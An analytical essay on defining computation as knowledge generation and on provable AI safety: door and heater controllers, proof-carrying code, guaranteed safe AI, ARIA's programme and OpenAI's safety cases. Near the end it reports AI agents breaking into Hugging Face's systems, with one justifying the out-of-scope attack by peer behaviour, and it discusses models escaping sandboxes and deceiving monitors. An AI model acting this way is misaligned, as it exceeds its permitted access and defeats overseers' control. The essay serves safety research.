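The first condition fails if a faulty program stops after dividing by 5 and prints "91 is prime". A programmer may be able to explain exactly why, but the statement does not follow from arithmetic. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen give the example of a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths proportional to their logarithms. Set to 7 and 13, it shows about 91. This is a computation if T covers multiplication, but not if T covers only addition, because the answer should then be 20.

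A machine that can report only whether a number is odd or even fails the second condition. The statement 91 = 7 × 13 still follows from arithmetic, but no correct explanation can show that this machine produces it. A sealed box that prints 7 × 13 for reasons nobody knows is a harder case. Its answer is right, but until someone supplies the explanation E, nobody has grounds under this definition to call the process a computation.

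Both conditions concern a single input. A sign that permanently displays "91 = 7 × 13" satisfies them for the input 91, since the statement is true and it is easy to explain why the sign displays it. The sign does not give the factors of 119, which are 7 and 17. The 2014 paper notes that the definition can be extended to one process that generates the corresponding knowledge for every input in a domain, but does not develop the extension. A guarantee of safety would need the extended form, because a system that is safe on one input may be dangerous on another.

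### The observer

An observer must judge whether the two conditions hold. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen treat this observer as a computation too. It receives all five parts, applies its own expertise, and returns 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Observers with different expertise may disagree, so whether a process counts as computation depends on the observer. For example, until about the 1980s, people did not speak of computation in nature because they were unaware of the mechanisms involved.

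To show that such disagreements are unavoidable, and not just the result of ignorance, the 2014 paper sketches a proof that no observer O can agree with every other observer about every process. Suppose O judges that process Q computes and that process R does not. An observer P can then examine any process X by asking O whether "X observing X" is a computation. If O answers yes, P behaves like R, and if O answers no, P behaves like Q. When P observes itself, O's verdict on "P observing P" is therefore wrong in both cases.

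This resembles the argument about a model that consults its own verifier, but the proof leaves out the explanation that O should receive with the process. Suppose that E has to be a formal proof and that κ comes with its own derivation, as the 2014 paper allows. An algorithm can then check both. If it returns 0, it has found only that this explanation fails, which remains true even if P then generates knowledge. If it returned 1, there would be a valid proof that P generates knowledge even though P would then fail to do so, which is impossible if the proof system proves only true statements. So the proposition limits observers that have to judge the process itself, but an observer can still check the proofs it receives.

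Wiedermann and van Leeuwen consider a similar solution. They write that if observers are computations, one must either accept that general observers will make mistakes or restrict what observers judge. They ask whether observers are useful only in domains whose theories the observers can handle.

### Rocks and the Chinese room

Some philosophers have asked whether a rock implements every finite machine, since one could label its successive physical states as the states of any such machine. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen hold that anyone who claims it does must name the theory, the input and the output, derive the output from the input, and explain why the rock produces that output.

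They think this is sometimes possible. Silicate rocks are all molten at about 1,200°C and all solid at about 600°C, and different ones melt at different temperatures in between. Someone who sees which samples have melted can estimate the temperature. Geology and physics supply the theory and explanation, though not in a fully formal way.

The philosopher John Searle suggested using a falling rock to compute the height of a cliff. A rock that falls for three seconds drops about ½ × 9.8 × 3² ≈ 44 metres, if air resistance is negligible. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen agree that this is a computation, but argue that the computer includes the rock, a stopwatch, and a person who can operate the stopwatch and apply the formula.

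Searle also devised the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, and the replies convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese. Searle argued that the person understands nothing. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen ask a simpler question, whether an observer who knows no Chinese could find out that the room generates knowledge. They think so, if the observer has a full description of the theory and an explanation of how the instructions implement it. The description would have to cover the language and the world that Chinese speakers talk about. But the observer could certify only that the room conforms to the description and explanation, not that it behaves as a Chinese speaker would, which only Chinese speakers can certify.

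Suppose a company gives an inspector a specification of safe behaviour for its AI system and a proof that the system meets it. A logician can check the proof without knowing anything about the field in which the system is used, but only someone who knows that field, such as a doctor or a driver, can judge whether the specification describes safe behaviour in a hospital or on a road.

### Reading knowledge off a machine

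The 2014 definition leaves open how to identify the knowledge in a physical process. *Knowledge, Representation and the Dynamics of Computation* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2017) gives a more mathematical version. Its action space contains the possible descriptions of a mechanism at a given moment, such as the contents of a computer's memory. Its knowledge space contains the items of knowledge that the mechanism might generate. A semantic map, δ, assigns an item of knowledge to some of the descriptions.

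The action space also has a topology, which specifies what it means for descriptions to be close. A computation is a continuous path through the action space or, in a digital machine, a sequence of steps. It must start at a description to which δ assigns knowledge, and if it ends, it must end at one too.

In one of their examples, the mechanism is a computer that runs programs. If a program is looking for the smallest factor of 91 greater than 1, δ assigns nothing while it is still dividing. When it stops, δ assigns the fact that the function computed by this program has the value 7 at 91. (The example needs a small repair. The definition requires δ to assign some knowledge at the start of the run, when the program is still working. It could assign knowledge of the input.)

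This map has a consequence for control that they do not mention. A faulty program that returns 1 for the input 91 also generates true knowledge, namely that its own function has the value 1 at 91. Finding the fault requires comparing the program's function with the one its programmer intended, which is in general a semantic question covered by Rice's theorem.

The 2017 version also requires δ to be a simple readout that does no substantial work beyond what the mechanism has already done. Otherwise, an observer could factorise 91 privately and then assign the answer to a state of a rock. But this version has no separate place for the explanation E, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann acknowledge that the version may not capture every aspect of their philosophy.

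The explanation appears again in van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's longer report, *Understanding Computation* (2019), which distinguishes an actor that produces something from a spectator that interprets it. The spectator sees a computation if the result is "explainable" and "provable" from the actor's premises. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also discuss Turing's 1948 remark that all machinery can be regarded as continuous, and argue that, under mild assumptions, any discrete processing system can be viewed as a rendering of a more general computational process.

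### Intelligence as knowledge generation

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen turned to AI in *Epistemic Computation and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a chapter in Müller's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*. They argue that accountability, introspection, creativity, free will and curiosity are particular kinds of knowledge generation that can be defined without choosing a machine or an algorithm. They treat self-improvement in the same way, using the notion of a self-improving theory.

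The 2014 definition suggests that an accountable system could include the derivation of each answer in its output, so that supervisors and others could check it. The 2014 paper also remarks that a cognitive system can often be seen as an observer viewing itself, but the system's reports about itself are harder to use, because each is another output that needs its own explanation. For example, a system might give the correct factors of 91 by looking them up, but report that it found them by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on.

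Creativity and self-improvement can change the theory itself. If a system derives 91 = 7 × 13 from arithmetic and stores it as a new axiom, later work becomes faster, but the same statements follow from the theory as before. A rule learned from examples, however, can make the theory inconsistent. Suppose the system learns that a number between 7 and 100 is prime unless 2, 3 or 5 divides it. This rule is wrong only about 49, 77 and 91. Once the system adds it to arithmetic, it can derive both that 91 is prime and that 91 = 7 × 13. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the first condition would no longer exclude anything. A supervisor would therefore have to check changes to the theory as carefully as changes to the program.

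The 2018 chapter also considers robots, whose physical skills are hard to capture in a formal theory. It suggests leaving these skills to specialised neural networks whose reliability is supported by statistical evidence, while a theory with checkable proofs governs how the networks work together. In the loading bay, a network might recognise people in camera images, and a guard that has been proved correct might block the door whenever the network reports a person. The network's accuracy limits the combined guarantee. Suppose the network misses one person in 10,000, and the controller tries to open the door 500 times a day while someone is in the bay. The door will then open on a person once every 20 days on average, even though the proof about the guard is correct.

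*Understanding and Controlling Artificial General Intelligent Systems*, another of their papers, appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of the AISB convention in Bath, edited by Bryson, De Vos and Padget. The 2018 chapter cites it as one of the works that set out the epistemic theory. Their reports of 2023 and 2024 connect that theory with their results on undecidability.

### Artificial wisdom

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023), in *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, disagree with the systems theorist Russell Ackoff, who predicted in 1988 that people would never be able to build machines that generate wisdom, because wisdom includes ethical judgement. They define wisdom as the correct application of knowledge through effective behaviour that aims at practical and ethical value. By their definition, an agent is wise if there is a theory of its domain, a separate ethical theory, and a "sagely specification"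 that it always meets. The specification prescribes what the agent should do in every situation, given the situations before it, and following it must create practical and ethical value at every moment.

By this standard, even an automatic door can be wise if it opens whenever someone needs to pass and never closes on anyone. The loading-bay controller that always returns SHUT is safe but not wise, because a door that never opens has no practical use. A guard can secure the ethical part of a specification while leaving the practical part to another program, so a proof about the guard would not show that the whole system is wise.

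The definition requires only that some ethical theory fits the agent's behaviour, and the 2023 report treats ethical theories as epistemic theories, which need not be true. Taken literally, the definition therefore allows an agent to be wise relative to a bad ethical theory. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen nearly say this when they write that an agent whose theories are too simple may appear foolish, and that the fault then lies in its design.

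They also conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent is wise, provided that some agents are wise and others are not. They cite their theorem on robots, but leave out its condition that the property be regular. They infer that one can validate a wise system only if its design guarantees wisdom. This goes too far, since someone might still find a proof about an existing system without a general algorithm.

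The later report, *Artificial Intelligence as a Pathway to Our Future* by Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), is more exact. It states that no general procedure can decide, by testing a given AI system or studying its description, whether the system will always act in line with specified human values. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that convincing evidence may still exist for a specific system, and they think it is probably obtainable for an automatic door and for a self-driving car.

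They are less hopeful about large language models and superintelligent systems. Systems that develop through learning may become opaque, so that nobody knows how or why they work in particular cases. These systems also have to act in an astronomical number of situations, which differ so much that it may be impossible to prescribe the right behaviour for all of them. This second point is an awkward admission, because a sagely specification has to prescribe the right behaviour for every situation. The obstacle is that many situations may have no single rule in common. Their number alone would not be an obstacle, since one sentence about the latest reading is enough to specify what the door controller must avoid on infinitely many lists.

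The 2024 report recommends that systems be safe by design and that people and machines consult each other before making major decisions. It also advises against developing the next version of a system until the current one is clearly consistent with human values. No general procedure can establish this consistency, so developers would need evidence about the particular version, or an invariant that covers every version.

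Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also repeat a comparison by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Parents are far more intelligent than their babies and still look after them, so a higher intelligence can have a duty of care towards a lower one. But babies did not design their parents, so the comparison doesn't show that the less intelligent party can create such a disposition, only that one can exist. The 2024 report acknowledges that our ignorance of the mechanism is a huge obstacle.

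### Why the limit remains

Rice's theorem still applies when computation is defined as knowledge generation, because whether a program generates the right knowledge on every input depends only on its outputs, and some programs do so while others do not. The construction for door controllers that always answer also works here. For any program e, one can write a program that returns the smallest factor of n greater than 1, unless e halts on its own text within n steps, in which case it returns 0. Anyone can follow the steps on a single input and explain the result, but no algorithm can decide for every e whether the program is right on every input.

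The 2018 chapter effectively requires the harder kind of evidence. The process must support whatever the theory can derive, "and vice versa", and there must be evidence for this. If T describes what a door controller may do, "vice versa" means that the controller does only what T allows. Evidence of this would guarantee safety as far as T is correct.

Requiring an explanation shifts the work from the observer to whoever must supply the explanation. The observer only has to check it, as a proof checker checks a proof. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen do not present their definition as a rule for supervisors, but a supervisor could use it as one by refusing every system whose builders cannot explain why it is safe. As with similar rules, the supervisor would also refuse some safe systems.

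A definition cannot enforce the rule, however. If nobody can explain an AI system, an observer may decline to call what it does computation, but the system will still act. An opaque network connected to the door's motor can open the door on a person whether or not what it does counts as computation. Somebody has to prevent unexplained systems from running, or limit what they can do.

### What follows if the theory is false

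The two conditions test whether an output agrees with T, but not whether T agrees with the world. Suppose T consists only of the rule that a number between 7 and 100 is prime unless 2, 3 or 5 divides it. The faulty program that stops after dividing by 5 then meets both conditions when it prints "91 is prime", so it generates knowledge within that theory.

For control, errors about the world are more serious. A false statement in T can lead to harm even if the reasoning is correct, as can a false axiom about a Gödel machine's environment. Suppose T states that the door's sensor detects every person. If the sensor misses someone lying on the floor, the controller may open the door on that person, although the derivation and the explanation are correct.

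Allowing false theories also helps to separate two kinds of failure. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the controller departed from T or whether T was wrong. If the controller departed from T, the program needs repair. If T was wrong, even a perfect program verifier would not have prevented the accident. A definition that allowed only true theories could not describe the many systems that reason correctly from false assumptions.

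### Domains without a formal theory

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen distinguish "theory-full" domains, such as arithmetic, from "theory-less" ones, such as everyday life, which people can describe only in natural language. In their 2014 paper, they place all computations related to artificial general intelligence in "theory-less observer-dependent domains". In such a domain, showing that κ follows from ω within T means giving an argument that somebody finds convincing. They accept that the reasoning is usually sketchy and depends on the observer's ability or willingness to fill the gaps. For example, a theologian may accept an explanation of God's existence that an atheist rejects.

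If a developer and a regulator disagree in this way about whether an AI system's advice was sound, the definition can clarify what they disagree about but gives them no procedure for settling it. They may rely on different theories, accept the same theory but disagree about what follows from it, or doubt the explanation of how the system works. Independent experts could help with each of these disputes, but they would be giving judgements rather than checking proofs.

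The 2023 report classes large language models as theory-less domains of this kind, with much stored knowledge and relatively short chains of inference. It describes their intelligence and wisdom as "illusory", because their knowledge of the world comes only from what people have written about it. It advises users who doubt an answer to ask the system for an explanation or alternative arguments, which should show whether the answer is well founded.

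This can help with the first condition, since users may find a mistake in the argument. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because the explanation E has to describe what caused the answer, and the model's reply may have had other causes. This hardly matters for the factors of 91, since anyone can check the answer by multiplying 7 by 13, but it does matter if the user wants to predict the system's next decision, which depends on how the system actually chooses.

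The 2014 paper argues that when people reason informally, the verbal argument for a conclusion is also evidence that the brain generated it, because the brain implements the reasoning. One piece of evidence then covers both conditions. Applying this standard to an AI system would remove the separate check on what caused its output. Suppose an AI purchasing agent recommends a supplier and gives a persuasive justification. The company can check by arithmetic that the order is below £1,000, but it has no formal theory of which supplier serves its interests best. Under this standard, the justification would count as evidence both that the choice was good and that the agent made it for the stated reasons, even though both claims could be false.

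## Systems built so that their properties can be proved

The guarded door controller was easy to prove safe because its programmer decided what would make it safe before writing the code. This is an example of "correctness-by-construction", which means building a system from parts and steps already proved to preserve the required property. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen write that their theorems about robots underscore the need for this approach in the design of all modern AI systems.

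They also write that inspecting and testing a robot's program "does not offer any advantage" for deciding its non-trivial properties. That claim is true only of a method that must work for every robot.

### Writing the program and the proof together

Suppose the loading-bay door may open only after three "clear" readings in a row. Let r be the number of "clear" readings in a row up to now. The programmer gives the controller a counter, c, and decides that c must never be larger than r. That decision determines most of the program:

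1. Before the first reading, r is 0, so c starts at 0.
2. After an "occupied" reading, r is 0, so the program sets c to 0.
3. After a "clear" reading, r has risen by 1, so the program may add 1 to c. It stops counting at 3 to save memory.
4. The program returns OPEN only if c is 3.

The first three lines keep c no larger than r after any number of readings, so when c is 3, r is at least 3 and the door may open. The proof took no extra work, because the programmer needed the same reasoning to write the code.

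An inspector given only the code would have to work out what c was for. That is easy here, but a large program may have thousands of variables and no record of what its authors intended.

Engineers have applied such methods to robots. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2019 survey by Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, lists formally verified control algorithms for surgical robots. It also lists a method that generates a robot's behaviour directly from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The example is a driverless car in a city.

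### An endless list of aligned systems

Melo and colleagues propose to build AI systems in a similar way. They start with a finite set of models that provably have the required property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any system built by applying these operations a finite number of times also has the property. That number has no upper limit, so the list of such systems is infinite. The ordered record of the models and operations used to build a system serves as proof that it has the property. Melo and colleagues see their proposal as close to that of Tegmark and Omohundro, who consider provably safe systems the only viable path to controllable general AI.

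The difficult step is proving that an operation preserves the property. Suppose two controllers each open the door only if the latest reading is "clear". A third controller that opens it when both would is safe, and so is one that opens it when either would. But a controller that passes on the first one's commands a second late is unsafe, because someone may enter the bay during that second. The delay still preserves the property of always returning a command, so each operation needs a separate proof for each property.

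In their preprint, Melo and colleagues recommend developing and using the "countable set" of AI systems with proofs of alignment. The set of all programs is also countable, so countability alone is not a reason to favour these systems. An infinite list of provably safe systems may also contain nothing useful. For example, adding lines of unused code to a controller that always returns SHUT produces infinitely many safe controllers, none of which ever opens the door. Because the safe controllers are not recursively enumerable, every list of provably safe controllers leaves out some safe ones. The value of the proposal depends on whether anyone can find parts and operations that generate the AI systems people want. Melo and colleagues do this for halting, since stacking a finite number of network layers preserves it, but for alignment they rely mainly on an output filter.

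### Programs that arrive with their proofs

People often run software that others wrote. With proof-carrying code, the producer supplies a proof along with the program, and the user needs only a simple checker:

1. The user publishes a rule that programs must obey and a formal system for proofs.
2. The producer sends a program and a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The checker works out from the program's text exactly which statement needs a proof, and tests whether the supplied proof establishes it.
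4. The user runs the program only if it passes this test.

For the three-readings controller, the producer would send the statement that c is never larger than r, and the checker would confirm the four short steps above. The checker never has to search for an invariant or decide whether one exists.

The third step prevents a producer from attaching a valid proof about some other program. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann's plan for a British research programme, treats such mismatches as a practical problem for regulators and companies, who need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them. If someone alters the program before it reaches the user, the checker works out a new statement from the altered text. Either the old proof doesn't fit the new statement, or it does and the altered program also obeys the rule.

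Researchers have applied formal proof to much larger programs than a door controller, such as the operating-system kernel seL4. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which memory and devices each program may use. With a proof about a kernel's source code, researchers must still assume or separately prove that the processor executes instructions as its makers describe and that the source code is translated correctly into those instructions. The specification must also forbid what an attacker would want to do. If it covers memory but not timing, for example, an attacker might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes.

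The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, published an interview with the researcher David Dalrymple titled *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He says a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, proved a decade ago that formally verified software "can be made meaningfully secure".

### Proofs about learned controllers

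Training produces a neural network by adjusting many numbers, so nobody designs the network around an invariant. A verifier has to work out afterwards why the network is safe, which takes a lot of computation even for networks much smaller than a language model. But a proof about the whole system that contains the network may need only one modest fact about the network itself.

Suppose a network controls the heater in a tank of water. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water is warmer than the room. Each minute, the tank loses a tenth of this difference, and the heater adds u degrees, where the network chooses u between 0 and 8. After one minute, the difference is

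x′ = 0.9x + u.

The water starts at room temperature, and x must never exceed 50. To prove this, it is enough to show that if x is at most 50 now, it will be at most 50 a minute later:

- If x is at most 46, then x′ is at most 41.4 + 8 = 49.4, whatever the network chooses.
- If x is between 46 and 50, then x′ is at most 45 + u, so it stays within the limit if the network chooses a u of at most 5.

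To prove the claim about endless operation, it is therefore enough to prove a claim about one step, that the network's output is at most 5 for every x between 46 and 50. Verification tools can check this for a small network without anyone having to understand how the network computes u.

The range "x is at most 50" is a simple certificate. A certificate is an object whose existence implies the property and which is much easier to check than to find. In a system with many interacting quantities, the safe region can be too complicated for any engineer to write down. Ammann proposes training neural networks to find such certificates and using a small, trusted checker to test them. She considers this promising for systems such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, where stability may be too hard to prove by ordinary methods. The checker must still confirm that a learned certificate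 meets its conditions throughout the region, which can again require verifying a network.

The proof also relies on the equation for the tank. A language model that advises the public has no comparable equation, since its effects depend on what millions of readers do with its answers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and others proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which aims to extend proofs like the one about the heater to powerful AI systems. Gerrit Großmann's position paper *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) lists its three parts:

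- **A world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the heater, this is the equation.
- **A safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable. For the heater, x must stay at or below 50.
- **A verifier** checks that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be probabilistic. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

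Dalrymple directed an ARIA programme based on similar ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million and describes a platform for maintaining world models and specifications and checking proof certificates. The original plan, from early 2024, also had the political aim of using demonstrations in safety-critical industries to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

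The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, Dalrymple announced that the programme would no longer fund a dedicated team to train specialised AI for this work. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved £18 million from that part of the programme to tools for writing and checking proofs. By May 2026, when Ammann was director, the programme had moved away from its political aim. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

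Its first area of application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invited researchers to find the most ambitious security-critical systems that current methods could verify. Such work could protect infrastructure from attacks by AI systems and people. But the proofs would be about the firewall, not the AI, so this project is more limited than the original one.

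The new plan depends on AI systems that write proofs. Ammann writes that AI agents now produce software far faster than anyone can verify it, and cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks. The test did not require a proof that the software was correct, so it is only indirect evidence that AI can take over the work of writing proofs. If AI can do that work, users with a proof checker again don't have to trust the author of a proof. Dalrymple adds that such a checker would help train AI models, since a model that has to prove a program correct in all cases cannot succeed by passing a few tests.

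This protection is weaker if the AI also writes the specification. Suppose an AI specifies door safety by writing, "If the latest reading is both 'occupied' and 'clear', the door stays shut." No reading is ever both, so every controller meets this specification, including one that always opens the door. A proof that a controller meets it is therefore no evidence that the door is safe. Ammann writes more generally that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and that people need better tools for finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

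### The specification and the model of the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI consider the specification and the world model its hardest parts. Großmann objects that the guarantees hold only if both are right, and that a sufficiently accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open, changing environment.

The heater shows how a valid proof can fail for this reason. Suppose someone insulates the tank, so that it loses a twentieth of the difference each minute instead of a tenth. If x is 50 and the network outputs 5, then x′ is 47.5 + 5 = 52.5, which is over the limit. The network has not changed, and every step of the proof is still correct. Even a procedure that could solve the halting problem would not have revealed the new insulation, so someone has to measure the tank.

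Ammann's plan also includes monitors that check, while the machine runs, whether observations agree with the world model. When x is 40 and u is 5, the original equation predicts 41 a minute later, but the insulated tank will reach 43. A monitor could detect the difference and switch off the heater well before the limit. This is practical because the model makes one precise prediction a minute. It is much harder to say what an accurate model of public opinion would predict after a chatbot has advised a million people.

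Großmann gives an example in which the necessary facts may not yet exist. An AI system helps a pharmaceutical company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. No world model the company could have written beforehand would have included this pathogen. The company could still prove narrower properties, such as that the system never sends its results outside the company.

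The rest of his paper makes three claims about alignment. The first is that alignment lacks a clear definition. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. If people call any harmful outcome "unintended" afterwards, almost any failure can count as misalignment, so he argues that developers must define the target in advance. This objection applies to every method in this section, because a property must be written down before anyone can prove it.

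His second claim is that alignment cannot be solved even with a fixed target. He cites the undecidability and complexity results for programs and networks, though he concedes that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify. He also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but he denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use.

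Großmann defends using worst-case results by arguing that a general guarantee must hold even in rare and difficult cases. But the undecidability results concern the most difficult systems, while a guarantee about one system must cover the most difficult inputs to that system. To show that open-ended use makes a guarantee impossible for a particular AI system, he has to rely on his other evidence, such as the difficulty of modelling the world and the failures of current training methods.

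The third claim is that alignment would not be enough. An aligned assistant might help a group of hackers by explaining an unfamiliar system, interpreting its logs and adapting some code. Each answer might be permissible, yet together they could make an attack possible. Großmann also argues that alignment does not carry over from individual systems to groups. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

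Under the proposal of Melo and colleagues, joining agents into a group is therefore another operation that needs a proof. Some properties of the individual agents also hold for the group. If no agent can send money, the group cannot either, provided that it has no other means of payment. But a spending limit of £1,000 per agent does not hold for the group, since ten agents can spend £10,000 between them.

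### Safety cases

When only some of the necessary facts have proofs, developers can combine those proofs with other evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. Safety-critical industries have historically used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case for the heater might contain the proof about x, a verifier's result for the network, measurements of the tank's heat loss and inspection records for the thermometer. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see which piece of evidence to question.

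OpenAI proposed something similar for AI training after a series of incidents. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann quotes one agent as saying that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) OpenAI writes that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

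OpenAI's guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatically pausing a training run if an alert goes unanswered. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company.

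A safety case has no mechanical checker, so people have to judge it. According to the Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second member of staff must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The company must be ready to pause the affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument.

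Like proof-carrying code, these rules put the burden of proof on the developer, since a run without an acceptable case should not continue. But a program checks the proof in proof-carrying code, while the reviewers here work for the company that wants to train the model and so have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's guidelines also give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*) doubts that the plan would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be a very large improvement.

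A safety case can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and relies on several layers of protection, so that others can help if one fails. Suppose a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model, fails to stop one escape attempt in 100, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. If every method that defeats the sandbox also deceives the monitor, one in 100 does. A safety case that uses the lower figure needs evidence of independence, and a capable model that looks for a way past both layers makes independence less likely. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape, which can reveal shared weaknesses but cannot show that none remain.

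A proof that a safeguard works remains valid as long as its assumptions are true, whereas a safety case is a judgement about risk based on present evidence and may need to be replaced after a discovery about the system's behaviour. But a safety case can address questions that nobody has formally specified, such as whether a model's written reasoning reveals its plans reliably enough for a monitor to be useful. OpenAI made this question central to another proposal on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.
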